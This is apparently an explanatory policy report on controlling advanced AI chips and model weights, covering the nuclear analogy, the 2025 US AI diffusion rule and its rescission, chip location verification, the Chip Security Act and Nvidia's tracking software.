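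The line between civil and military nuclear material is not perfectly sharp. France separates plutonium from civil fuel, and some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium. But inspectors can measure enrichment, and a power programme would have to explain uranium enriched to 90 per cent. Inspectors can't tell a chip's purpose from a similar measurement, because an H100 does the same arithmetic for a cancer researcher and a weapons designer.

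Kahn and Horowitz argue more broadly that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a weapon. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so strict control of uranium doesn't burden most industries, whereas strict control of AI would affect nearly all of them. Huang was blunter after Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Tom's Hardware reported him saying that a billion people have Nvidia processors and that he recommends them to his family. Most of those are gaming chips well below the export thresholds, so the remark has little bearing on controls on the H100. His general point that the chips have ordinary uses is still reasonable, since most buyers of H100s are ordinary businesses.

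Supporters of chip controls propose technical ways to distinguish training a model from running one. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that connect only to an approved list of other chips and need permission to switch from running models to training them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes limiting the speed of the links between chips. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange their adjustments to the weights, so slow links severely slow training. Running a model needs fast links only within the small group of chips that holds one copy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would issue signed records of the type and size of the work they had done.

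These proposals could restrain a government that is secretly training a large model. They would be weaker against newer training methods, in which a model produces huge numbers of trial answers and learns from the good ones, because much of that work looks like ordinary use of a model. They do nothing about a terrorist who asks a finished model for help, because the chips process that question the same way as a student's.

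Critics of the comparison would regulate conduct and products instead. Afina and Lewis suggest an approach like that of the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged releases and audits. Klyman and Piliero point to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which limited how American and Soviet ships behaved without limiting the ships themselves. These approaches suit companies and governments that can be held to their promises, but they would do little to stop a terrorist group with a downloaded model, which is the kind of threat the nonproliferation proposals address.

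### Copying

A second bomb takes another 25 kilograms of uranium-235 and 5,400 units of enrichment work, while a second copy of Mistral Large 4 takes only a download. Mistral released the weights in late October 2026, after a few weeks of testing with developers, security specialists and government authorities. The company acknowledges that the model could make real cyberattacks easier, and reports that it refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests. However, Klyman and Piliero note that retraining a model to remove such guardrails is easy and cheap.

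Sastry and colleagues agree that nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel to the release of model weights. Information about bomb design has spread without producing many new nuclear powers, because people who have it still lack the fissile material. Downloading released weights is like getting the enriched uranium along with the bomb design. Someone with moderate machine-learning skill can then use the model without the thousands of chips needed to train it.

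Hendrycks and colleagues don't dispute any of this, and their measures for weights all apply before release. A government can guard a secret weights file much as it guards a uranium store, with locks, vetting and restricted access. Material accounting doesn't carry over to weights, though. An inventory would reveal that 5 kilograms of uranium had been stolen, but not that a weights file had been copied, because the original would still be there.

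The nuclear comparison supports controls on large clusters of chips, because few companies can make the chips, inspectors can count them in a declared building, and a government needs thousands of them to train a leading model. For model weights, it supports secrecy before release but offers almost nothing afterwards. Once a model with a trillion weights is public, chip controls would have to keep 13 H100s away from a terrorist group to stop it from running the model, and that is far below the threshold of about 750 in the American remote-access rule.

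## What did the 2025 AI diffusion rule do, and why was it rescinded?

The AI diffusion rule is the closest any government has come to licensing AI chips worldwide. The Biden administration published it in January 2025, a week before leaving office, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy and was the first US export control on model weights. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

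### Three tiers of countries

Before the diffusion rule, exporters of advanced chips needed a licence only for certain destinations. The bureau had started with China in 2022 and a year later added most other countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, including much of the Middle East. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any destination, unless one of its exceptions applied.

Lawyers and journalists sorted the world into three tiers according to how generous the exceptions were, and their counts differ slightly. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* gives 18 countries for the top tier, while the rule's own list has 19 names because it includes the United States. Counting from the rule gives these groups:

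- Top tier: the United States, Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan
- Middle tier: all other countries, which comes to 152 members of the United Nations
- Bottom tier: the 23 countries then in group D:5, plus Macau

The middle tier included Saudi Arabia, India, Brazil and Singapore, but also Switzerland, Israel and 17 of the 27 members of the European Union. Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, were in the same tier as countries with no security ties to the United States.

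A buyer's tier depended on its owners as well as its location. A Canadian subsidiary of an Indian company couldn't use the top tier's exception, and a Canadian subsidiary of a Chinese company faced a presumption of denial, as if it were in China.

Top-tier companies could buy unlimited chips if they first signed a certificate promising not to pass the chips on to companies outside the tier, and not to rent such companies enough computing power to train a model whose weights the rule controlled. The seller had to send the certificate to the bureau only if the buyer was receiving chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 253 million, or about 16,000 H100s.

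### How many chips could a middle-tier country buy?

The rule set its limits in TPP. An H100 has a score of 15,840, so the limits convert as follows:

| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, with assurances from the country's government | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
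| An authorised company in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| An authorised company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Small orders needed no licence, but the buyer had to certify that it was within its yearly limit, and the seller had to ship to it directly, without a distributor. The limit applied to the whole corporate group, so a company couldn't raise it by creating subsidiaries.

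Larger orders needed a licence. Officials would approve these by default until the country had used up its allocation, and refuse them after that. The allocation was the same for every middle-tier country, so Malta could license as many chips as India. A government that promised to protect the chips in line with American security interests could have its allocation doubled.

The rule also let companies apply for two kinds of standing authorisation to receive chips at their data centres. A company from the top tier could become a "universal validated end user", which let it build data centres anywhere outside the bottom tier. It could put no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. An American company with a million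 H100s could have placed up to 500,000 abroad, with at most 250,000 in the middle tier and 70,000 in, say, the United Arab Emirates.

Companies based elsewhere, except in bottom-tier countries, could become a "national validated end user" for one country at a time. Their limits rose every quarter until 2027 and were separate from the country's allocation. The bureau set these limits about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the cluster it expected a leading developer to need. That estimate looks reasonable for the early part of the schedule, since an authorised company could have had 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025, and xAI's first Colossus cluster reached that size in 2024.

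### One order from start to finish

Suppose a Polish cloud company had wanted 10,000 H100s in early 2026. The order's TPP would have been 158.4 million, well above the small-order limit, and Poland wasn't on the top-tier list. The seller would have had to apply for a licence and attach a firm purchase order, so that nobody could reserve part of Poland's allocation without a real buyer.

Officials would then have checked who owned the company. If it had no parent in the bottom tier and enough of Poland's allocation remained, they would have reviewed the order with a presumption of approval. The licence would normally have been valid for a year. The order would have used a fifth of Poland's allocation through 2027, so officials would have refused further applicants after about five orders of this size.

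The Polish company could have avoided the country allocation by becoming a national validated end user. In early 2026 this would have let it hold up to 1.9 billion TPP, or about 120,000 H100s, in Poland. In return, it would have had to accept conditions much closer to nuclear safeguards than to the terms of an ordinary export licence. It would have had to give the bureau a list of its current and potential customers, report its chip inventory twice a year and accept on-site reviews of its records. It would also have had to show that it didn't depend on advanced chips made by Chinese companies, and that it could verify that its own chips were still in Poland. For the location checks, the bureau suggested timing signals between the chips and nearby secure servers.

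### The control on model weights

The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models, those whose weights haven't been published, if they were trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. It also applied to foreign developers who had trained such models on chips subject to the American rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security used training compute as a proxy for capability but accepted that better measures might emerge.

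The time a developer needs to reach that threshold depends on how many chips it has:

$$t = \frac{10^{26}}{N \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4}$$

Here *N* is the number of H100s, 9.9 × 10¹⁴ is the number of operations an H100 can do per second, and 0.4 is a realistic share of that speed for a large training run. Training would take almost five years with the 1,700 chips of a small order, and about two months with the 50,000 chips of a full country allocation. If one developer could get all the chips in the allocation, a middle-tier country could therefore still have trained a model above the threshold, but it couldn't have kept up with the leading companies as their clusters grew.

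By default, officials would refuse a licence to send controlled weights to any company from outside the top tier of countries. A company from a top-tier country could store them on its own servers in most of the world without a licence if the site met certain security standards. Developers could still legally let foreigners use a model over the internet, since the weights stay on their servers.

Open-weight models were exempt. In January 2025 the bureau knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that the benefits for small companies and independent safety researchers outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, because nobody has a reason to steal a model when a better one is free. This second exemption was sensible, but it meant that developers outside American control could weaken the rule. For example,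 a Chinese company that published a very good model would have raised the threshold at which the rule covered closed American models.

### Which actors did officials have in mind?

The bureau's main stated aim was to reduce the risk that "countries of concern", meaning group D:5 and Macau, would get the most advanced models or the means to train them. It cited reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in places where sellers needed no licence. The rule built on the bureau's earlier chip controls, which were mostly about the Chinese military and surveillance.

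The bureau discussed non-state actors in a few passages. It cited a Department of Homeland Security finding that AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier for states and non-state actors to develop. Its clearest example was a terrorist organisation obtaining a model's weights, which would give it permanent use of everything the model could do. The rule's strict review of weights was partly a response to this risk, since one leak would be enough.

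The rule's measures suited states much better than terrorist groups. A terrorist group rarely has its headquarters in a listed country, and the rule allowed buyers 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, about 130 times what it takes to run a trillion-weight model. Selling to designated terrorists was already illegal, so the caps on ordinary buyers added little protection against them. The control on weights was more relevant, but it covered exports and didn't stop anyone from stealing weights from a server in California. It also didn't restrict open weights or access to models over the internet, which are the easiest ways for a small group to use AI.

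### Why the middle tier saw most of the change

The rule kept the presumption of denial that embargoed states already faced. American officials had little more to refuse a buyer in China, so they turned to the countries that chips and computing power passed through on the way there. The bureau described the changes for the top tier as minimal. The rule mainly affected the middle tier, where a country like Switzerland went from needing no licence to having a quota.

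The risk of diversion explains the licences and the questions about customers, but it doesn't fully explain the caps. Even a few thousand smuggled chips can be very useful, and India could have stayed below its allocation while half of those chips were smuggled to China. If smuggling were the only concern, the bureau could have approved any number of chips for buyers with good security. Instead, even authorised companies had to stay about a year behind the frontier.

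The caps make more sense as a way to decide where companies would train the most advanced models. The bureau wanted the largest clusters in places with a low risk of theft or misuse, and it also counted American technological leadership as a security interest. *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a White House fact sheet released with the rule, called it essential that "the world’s AI runs on American rails". That goal goes beyond nonproliferation aimed at embargoed states. Brazil, for example, faced a limit on its largest AI projects although nobody had accused it of wanting to misuse them.

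Nuclear suppliers also restrict enrichment technology for countries they consider friendly, but those countries agreed to a bargain under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The middle-tier countries had no such treaty, and the United States set their limits in a rule published in the Federal Register.

### The case for the rule

Supporters could point to a real gap, because if exports to China need a licence but exports to Singapore do not, a Chinese buyer will look for a front company in Singapore. Under a worldwide requirement, the American government would have known where large shipments were going, and moving the front company to the next uncontrolled country would no longer have helped. The bureau added that there is some risk of theft even with a trustworthy buyer in an allied country. It most wanted to protect the biggest clusters and newest models.

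The rule also dealt with remote access. If a cloud company trained a model above the threshold for a Chinese customer and handed over the weights, the handover could count as an export requiring a licence, and the company could be liable for aiding a violation. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025), a lawyer's commentary, argues that dropping the rule reopened this route for AI development in China. The rule had only partly closed it, however, because training a smaller model wasn't covered. By outside estimates, the Chinese company DeepSeek used only about 3 per cent of the threshold to train V3, its leading model of December 2024.

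The bureau also argued that a staged spread of AI would give governments time to study and prepare for the risks of each generation of models before the largest clusters and most advanced weights reached the rest of the world. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar argument for delaying rogue actors, but the rule would have delayed most of the world's countries.

Anthropic supported the rule in April 2025 but wanted parts of it to be stricter. It proposed a lower limit on orders without a licence, because smugglers could place many orders just below the existing limit of 1,700 H100s. The bureau had tried to prevent this by counting purchases per corporate group, but smugglers who set up front companies could also sign false certificates. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the controls, since it sells access to its models and competes with Chinese developers.

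### The case against it

Nvidia and AMD argued that the limits would push countries towards Chinese suppliers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft's Brad Smith told a Senate hearing that the rule had sent 120 nations the message that they "couldn’t necessarily count on us" for the AI they needed. All three companies sell to the middle tier, but they could still be right about how their customers would react.

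It is hard to judge how many countries would have switched. In 2025 Chinese factories made far less AI computing power than American companies could supply, so a country that reached its limit couldn't simply have bought the rest from Huawei. Most middle-tier countries probably weren't going to license 50,000 H100s by 2027 anyway. The argument is stronger for governments making long-term plans, because the bureau set no allocations beyond 2027. A country designing a data centre for 2028 couldn't know how many American chips it would be able to buy.

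Allied governments objected to the ranking itself. Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, said that EU countries should be able to buy advanced chips without limits and were an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". The European complaint was also practical, because the EU is a single market in which a French company could buy freely while a Portuguese competitor needed a licence. The commentary on Mondaq also listed the treatment of Iceland, Israel and much of the EU among the rule's possible flaws.

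Companies also complained about the paperwork. The bureau estimated that the rule would add 800 submissions, a small number for a worldwide licensing system, but that estimate doesn't count sales the rule would have prevented or the cost of meeting the security standards.

When the Commerce Department dropped the rule, it mostly repeated these objections. Swanson (2025), in *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*, summarises its reasons as unnecessary burdens on industry, friction with partners relegated to "second-tier" status, and harm to American innovation. Because the caps had never limited anyone, both sides were making predictions that could not be checked against experience.

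### From non-enforcement to removal

The announcement on 13 May 2025 came while President Trump was visiting the Gulf, where governments wanted far more chips than the rule would have allowed. News reports that week described a preliminary deal for the United Arab Emirates to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The rule would ordinarily have allowed the country about 50,000 H100s over three years.

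Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). He promised a replacement that would give trusted countries access while keeping the technology from adversaries. Many news reports called this a rescission, but the rule's text stayed in the regulations. A company that sold 5,000 H100s to Portugal without a licence would still have been breaking the rule, protected only by Kessler's instruction. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to judge the risk for themselves.

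The older controls stayed in force. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), exporters still needed licences for China, most of the Middle East and Chinese-owned companies anywhere. The bureau also issued guidance that partly replaced the rule. It warned that training models for Chinese companies on rented chips could be a sign of weapons or military-intelligence work, a much weaker measure than requiring a licence. It also warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking American export law. This was another way to address the fear that customers would turn to China, by making Chinese chips legally risky rather than making American ones easier to buy.

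In July 2025 the Trump administration went further towards promoting exports with an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which made it a goal for other countries to adopt American AI technology and standards. The Biden administration had also wanted the world to run on American technology. The two differed mainly on how much of the computing power could be located abroad and who would control it.

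In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the head of the Government Accountability Office to decide whether the press release announcing the rescission was itself legally a rule. If it was, the Congressional Review Act would have required the department to report it to Congress before it took effect.

The bureau formally ended the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, 18 months after announcing its rescission, when it published its remote-access rule. The bureau said the diffusion rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA. The delay may partly reflect disagreement inside the government. The bureau described the new rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as evidence of a split over whether to issue it.

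Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) confirms that the new rule removed the worldwide licensing framework, along with its country allocations and data-centre quotas. Poland and Switzerland can again buy chips without a quota. The new rule requires licences for five countries from the old middle tier that officials consider likely diversion routes, and it restricts renting large amounts of computing power to companies from embargoed states.

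Rescinding the diffusion rule also ended its control on model weights. An American developer no longer needs that licence to send the weights of a closed model to a middle-tier company, and it can store them on its own servers in a middle-tier country without meeting the rule's security standards. But the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models showed that the government can still restrict a particular model.

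## Can AI chips be tracked the way nuclear material is?

The diffusion rule included checks on where chips were after their sale, and interest in such checks continued after the rule ended. In early December 2026 Congress was close to making some form of tracking a condition of exporting advanced chips, and Nvidia had just said it would require some foreign customers to use tracking software.

### How a chip can show where it is

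*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), an early study from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares three ways to verify a chip's location. GPS is accurate to within 100 metres, but its signals may not get through the walls of a data centre, and $200 of equipment is enough to fake them. A chip could instead report which mobile masts and wifi routers are nearby, but it would probably need an extra antenna, and smugglers could fake those signals too. The third method, timing a message to the chip and back, locates the chip only to within 10 to 1,000 kilometres, but it is much harder to fake because no signal travels faster than light.

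A timing check has four steps:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key, a long number unique to that chip, inside the chip.
2. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip uses its key to sign the number and sends it back. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance, because the number is new each time, and no other machine can give it without the key.
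4. The landmark checks the signature and records how long the answer took.

The delay sets a maximum distance:

$$d \leq \frac{v \times t}{2}$$

Here *d* is the distance to the chip, *v* is the signal's speed and *t* is the round-trip time, which the formula halves because the message travels both ways. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 kilometres away.

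The chip is usually much closer than the response time suggests, because cables don't run straight and every router adds a little delay. A slow answer therefore proves very little, but a quick one proves that the chip is near. That is often enough for export controls, because officials mainly need to rule out the forbidden country. Suppose a company has a licence to keep a chip in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres away, so an answer from there would take at least 20 milliseconds by fibre. An answer within 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 kilometres of Singapore. To allow for satellite links, whose signals travel at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, a cautious official would count only answers faster than 13 milliseconds as proof that the chip is not in Hainan.

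Using several landmarks narrows down a chip's location, because each one gives a circle and the chip must be where the circles overlap. An unsigned technical proposal, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, recommends taking about 20 measurements from each landmark and keeping the fastest, because congestion can only add delay. It also recommends that officials compare readings over hours or days before suspecting anyone.

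### What has worked so far

Researchers have run a rudimentary version of location verification on Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald (2026) in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration used Google cloud servers as landmarks, which suggests that nobody would have to build a special network first. Companies already use the basic technique commercially, timing signals to check that data is stored in the right country, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*.

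The better accuracy figures come from tests on ordinary computers. The location service in *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), which was tried mainly in the United States, placed machines to within 100 kilometres across much of the area tested. That is easily precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Seoul from North Korea, which is about 50 kilometres away, so data centres near such borders would need landmarks close by.

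The costs look small. Avellar and Grunewald put the change to the chips' firmware at under $1 million and the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, for 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each. There is less agreement about the time needed. Avellar and Grunewald say timing checks could be ready in about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates two to four years. One reason for the longer estimate is that an owner might remove the check by reinstalling older firmware. The H100 has some protection against this, but probably not enough, so a secure version could require new chips.

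### What a location check misses

A chip can respond to a timing check only when it is switched on and connected. Smugglers often divert chips while they are boxed and in transit, and the check would not detect this until somebody plugged them in. A smuggler can also keep a chip offline or block the landmark's messages. A chip that doesn't respond might be in a warehouse, broken or running in Shenzhen, and officials can't investigate unless they know who was supposed to have it.

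Even a perfect location check would not show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent H100s in a Malaysian data centre, and the check will correctly show that they are in Malaysia. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is meant to close that gap.

Location checks are weakest against terrorist groups. A group running a downloaded model on 13 stolen H100s would not need to connect them to the internet. The chips would stop responding to the checks, which would lead investigators to the company that lost them rather than to the group.

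### Books, seals and samples

Nuclear accounting starts from a declared stock, and AI chips have no equivalent. BIS export filings show what companies shipped, but not what is in a building today. BIS record-keeping rules don't require ordinary buyers to keep inventory logs, although data centres with a special authorisation must keep them and report twice a year. A chip may also pass from Nvidia through a server maker, a distributor and several resellers before it reaches its user. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners.

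With a registry, inspectors could audit chips much as they audit nuclear material. They wouldn't need to read every serial number, since a random sample finds large losses quickly. If a share *f* of the chips is missing and the inspector asks to see *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one missing chip is about

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If 1,000 chips are missing from a site that should have 10,000, checking a sample of 30 has a 96 per cent chance of revealing the loss. If only 13 are missing, the chance is about 4 per cent, and the inspector would have to check around a fifth of the chips to raise it to 95 per cent. Those 13 could also pass for failed chips. One supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 per cent of its Nvidia chips each year because of faults, and at that rate this site would replace 45 a year. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect diversion large enough to help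 a government train models, but it is likely to miss the few chips needed to run one.

Timing checks improve on this because a computer can query all 10,000 chips every day at almost no cost. Nuclear inspectors have no comparably cheap way to check a tank of dissolved plutonium. Avellar and Grunewald suggest another check that needs no inspector on site. Officials would pick a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to the nearest American embassy.

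Inspections can miss smuggled chips. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling, and alleged that the scheme used non-working replica servers with copied labels to fool inspectors. A nuclear inspector who doubts a label can measure the material's radiation. The closest equivalent for chips is to switch the server on and have it sign a message with its cryptographic key.

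Nuclear inspectors use seals to show whether anyone has opened a container since their last visit. Seals suit spent fuel that sits untouched for years, but they would be awkward on servers that technicians open for repairs. Cameras would suit data centres better. The IAEA puts its cameras in housings that reveal tampering, and data centres could do the same, although an operator might now replace the picture with AI-generated video. Avellar and Grunewald suggest countering this in live video tours by having staff do unpredictable things, such as holding up a code the inspector has just given them.

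The IAEA also has a legal advantage, because members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agree to inspections. American officials who want to inspect a data centre in Malaysia depend on licence conditions and the cooperation of the Malaysian government.

### Who would do the checking?

The IAEA has around 275 inspectors, who make about 3,000 visits a year to some 1,300 nuclear sites. BIS made a little over 1,000 checks on foreign buyers a year in the early 2020s, and those had to cover everything it controls, including machine tools and aircraft parts. Its budget was about $191 million in fiscal year 2024. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would leave the bureau short of resources, and describe its technology as outdated.

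The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the proposed tracking law would require ten full-time employees and cost $12 million through 2031. Those employees would write rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, which leaves little time for visiting data centres. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit private auditors, as governments do in other industries, but no accreditation system exists yet.

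The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, from Republican Senator Mike Rounds and Democratic Senator Mark Warner, would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, BIS would have to open a secure reporting system within 120 days and begin an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Employers could not punish staff who report violations. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the House.

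Rewards for reporting smuggling make sense because smugglers need helpers, such as a warehouse worker who sees labels coming off. They can also expose cases that no timing check can detect, including chips that never come online. But BIS would still have to investigate the reports, and it may be unable to collect a fine from a shell company that has closed.

### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, four days before the Trump administration abandoned the diffusion rule. A bipartisan House version followed, which would have required a location check on advanced chips within 180 days but left the choice of technique open. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) also stated that better detection of smuggling could allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries. In July the White House's AI Action Plan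 told the government to explore using location features on advanced chips.

Industry groups asked for a technical review first. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which Nvidia belongs, and TechNet complained to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about "burdensome" tracking requirements. In March 2026 the SIA called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Democratic Representative Bill Foster, one of the sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him something different in private. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview. Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, but his account fits with the company's own work on location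 software.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a looser version on 26 March 2026. Laiba Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, quotes its main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). The Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" and could choose among several kinds, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman objects that these audits need not be surprise visits, so an owner could prepare for them. Companies' own signed statements are another option, according to Newsroom America. Commerce could therefore satisfy the act without requiring any timing checks.

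The same version gives Commerce up to two years to study stronger measures and up to two more to require them. If the act became law in December 2026 on those terms, the first requirement would be due by December 2027 and the stronger measures might not arrive until late 2030, though Commerce could move faster. The version also allows but doesn't require the department to record where each exported chip is and who has it, so there may be no registry to compare the checks with.

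Congress's leaders then agreed to add the act to the annual defence authorisation bill, which has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval the act needed, approved it on 3 December 2026, according to the reporter Maggie Eastland. Her sources said the text had changed little. She reported that exported chips would need either location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion to countries such as China. On 4 December the final text was still unpublished, and the defence bill had yet to pass both chambers and reach the president.

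### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 and at first made it optional for customers. On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (firms whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia says these firms can use the tool to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where, and that it already covers more than 100,000 chips. The company also promised to continue its own checks at customers' sites.

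The software is a small program on each server that sends data about the chips to an Nvidia cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It works on the H100's generation and the next two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but only the newer two can use it to prove their identity cryptographically. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has been developing a way to check a chip's location from signal delays to its own servers, starting with Blackwell chips. The company has not explained exactly how auditors will confirm a location or when the requirement starts. It also has not said what happens to a customer that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

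This is still the largest step so far towards tracking chips after sale, but it leaves gaps. The announcement names neoclouds but not, for example, manufacturers that buy chips for their own use. A smuggler's shell company can promise to install the software and then disappear. And 100,000 chips is about the number in xAI's first Colossus cluster in 2024, while Nvidia sells millions of data-centre chips a year.

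### Could a smuggler cheat?

The most serious technical worry is that someone could steal the key a chip uses to sign messages. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip could extract its key. A computer in Malaysia could then sign messages on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen, and the response times would suggest that the chip was in Malaysia. They propose identifying each chip by its hardware characteristics instead, and their method recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. James Petrie, a chip security specialist quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), thinks extraction would need highly specialised tools, because Nvidia's key is on the chip itself.

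A second trick works when landmarks assume that messages travel at normal internet speeds, which gives tighter estimates. A smuggler with a fast, direct private fibre line could then make a chip seem closer than it is. The formula above resists this because it uses the speed of light in fibre, but it gives a wider circle. Someone could also hack the landmarks.

Supporters reply that the checks only have to make smuggling more expensive and riskier. IAPS argues that, combined with a registry, the checks would make large-scale cheating impractical for almost anyone except a state. That is persuasive for a trader with a warehouse in Johor, but less reassuring about China, the Chip Security Act's main target, because its government has the engineers to attack the chips. Still, opening thousands of expensive chips without breaking them would be a slow way to get computing power.

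### Would buyers accept it?

Opponents have compared chip tracking to the Clipper Chip, an American proposal of the 1990s to give the government access to encrypted calls. A timing check reveals much less, since it gives only a chip's rough location and nothing about the data on it. The privacy objection is stronger against Fleet Intelligence, which sends information about a foreign company's machines to an American company.

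In 2025 Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and the company replied that they contain no "kill switches" or back doors. Timing checks need neither, but Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have a valid licence before it could connect. A buyer in Jakarta could reasonably worry that accepting timing checks makes the licence requirement more likely.

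Some opponents expect customers to switch to non-American suppliers. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, says that Congress put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons in 1998, and that foreign manufacturers then sold satellites advertised as free of American parts. He also notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite precedent is a fair warning. The Huawei figure is weaker evidence, because those sales were inside China, where American controls already limited Nvidia. It doesn't show how a Malaysian or Brazilian buyer would respond to a location check.

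Tracking could also help sales if officials approve more exports when they can check on the chips afterwards. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed an executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with an Asian hub in Malaysia. The executive called the new rules "another hurdle" for honest customers, but said his company would gladly install the software if it helped them get approval. This suggests that buyers' willingness to accept tracking depends on what the US government offers in return, and the committee's version of the act doesn't promise faster licences.

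### Chips already sold

Congress can't attach new export conditions to chips that have already left the country. Nvidia could send a firmware update to older models, but smugglers have no reason to install it, and the H100s already in China will never respond to a landmark server's location check. If officials asked every legal buyer to run the update, they could still expose some past diversion, because a company that had secretly resold its chips would have none to run it on. But officials would need to know who bought the chips, and there is no registry. For chips that went through shell companies, the last recorded buyer may no longer exist.

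## Whom do chip rules for embargoed states bind in practice?

The American chip rules cover 22 embargoed states and Macau, but nearly all the demand they hold back comes from China. China produces about five-sixths of the 22 countries' combined GDP, and Russia about a tenth. Nvidia's revenue from China, including Hong Kong, was $17 billion in the year to January 2025, but it stopped selling to Russia in 2022. Eastland reported that even in the three months to October 2026, Nvidia made $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips.

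Chinese companies have got around the rules by having chips smuggled in and by renting them abroad. Both routes run mainly through Southeast Asia, so the newest American restrictions fall on countries that are not under embargo.

### Smuggled chips

The American prosecutions vary a lot in size. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged a group with sending chips through Thailand and Malaysia. Asianet Newsable also describes this route, citing a House committee on China. The group allegedly got 400 Nvidia A100s into China. The A100 is the generation before the H100 and has less than a third of its total processing performance, so by that measure the alleged shipments equaled about 125 H100s.

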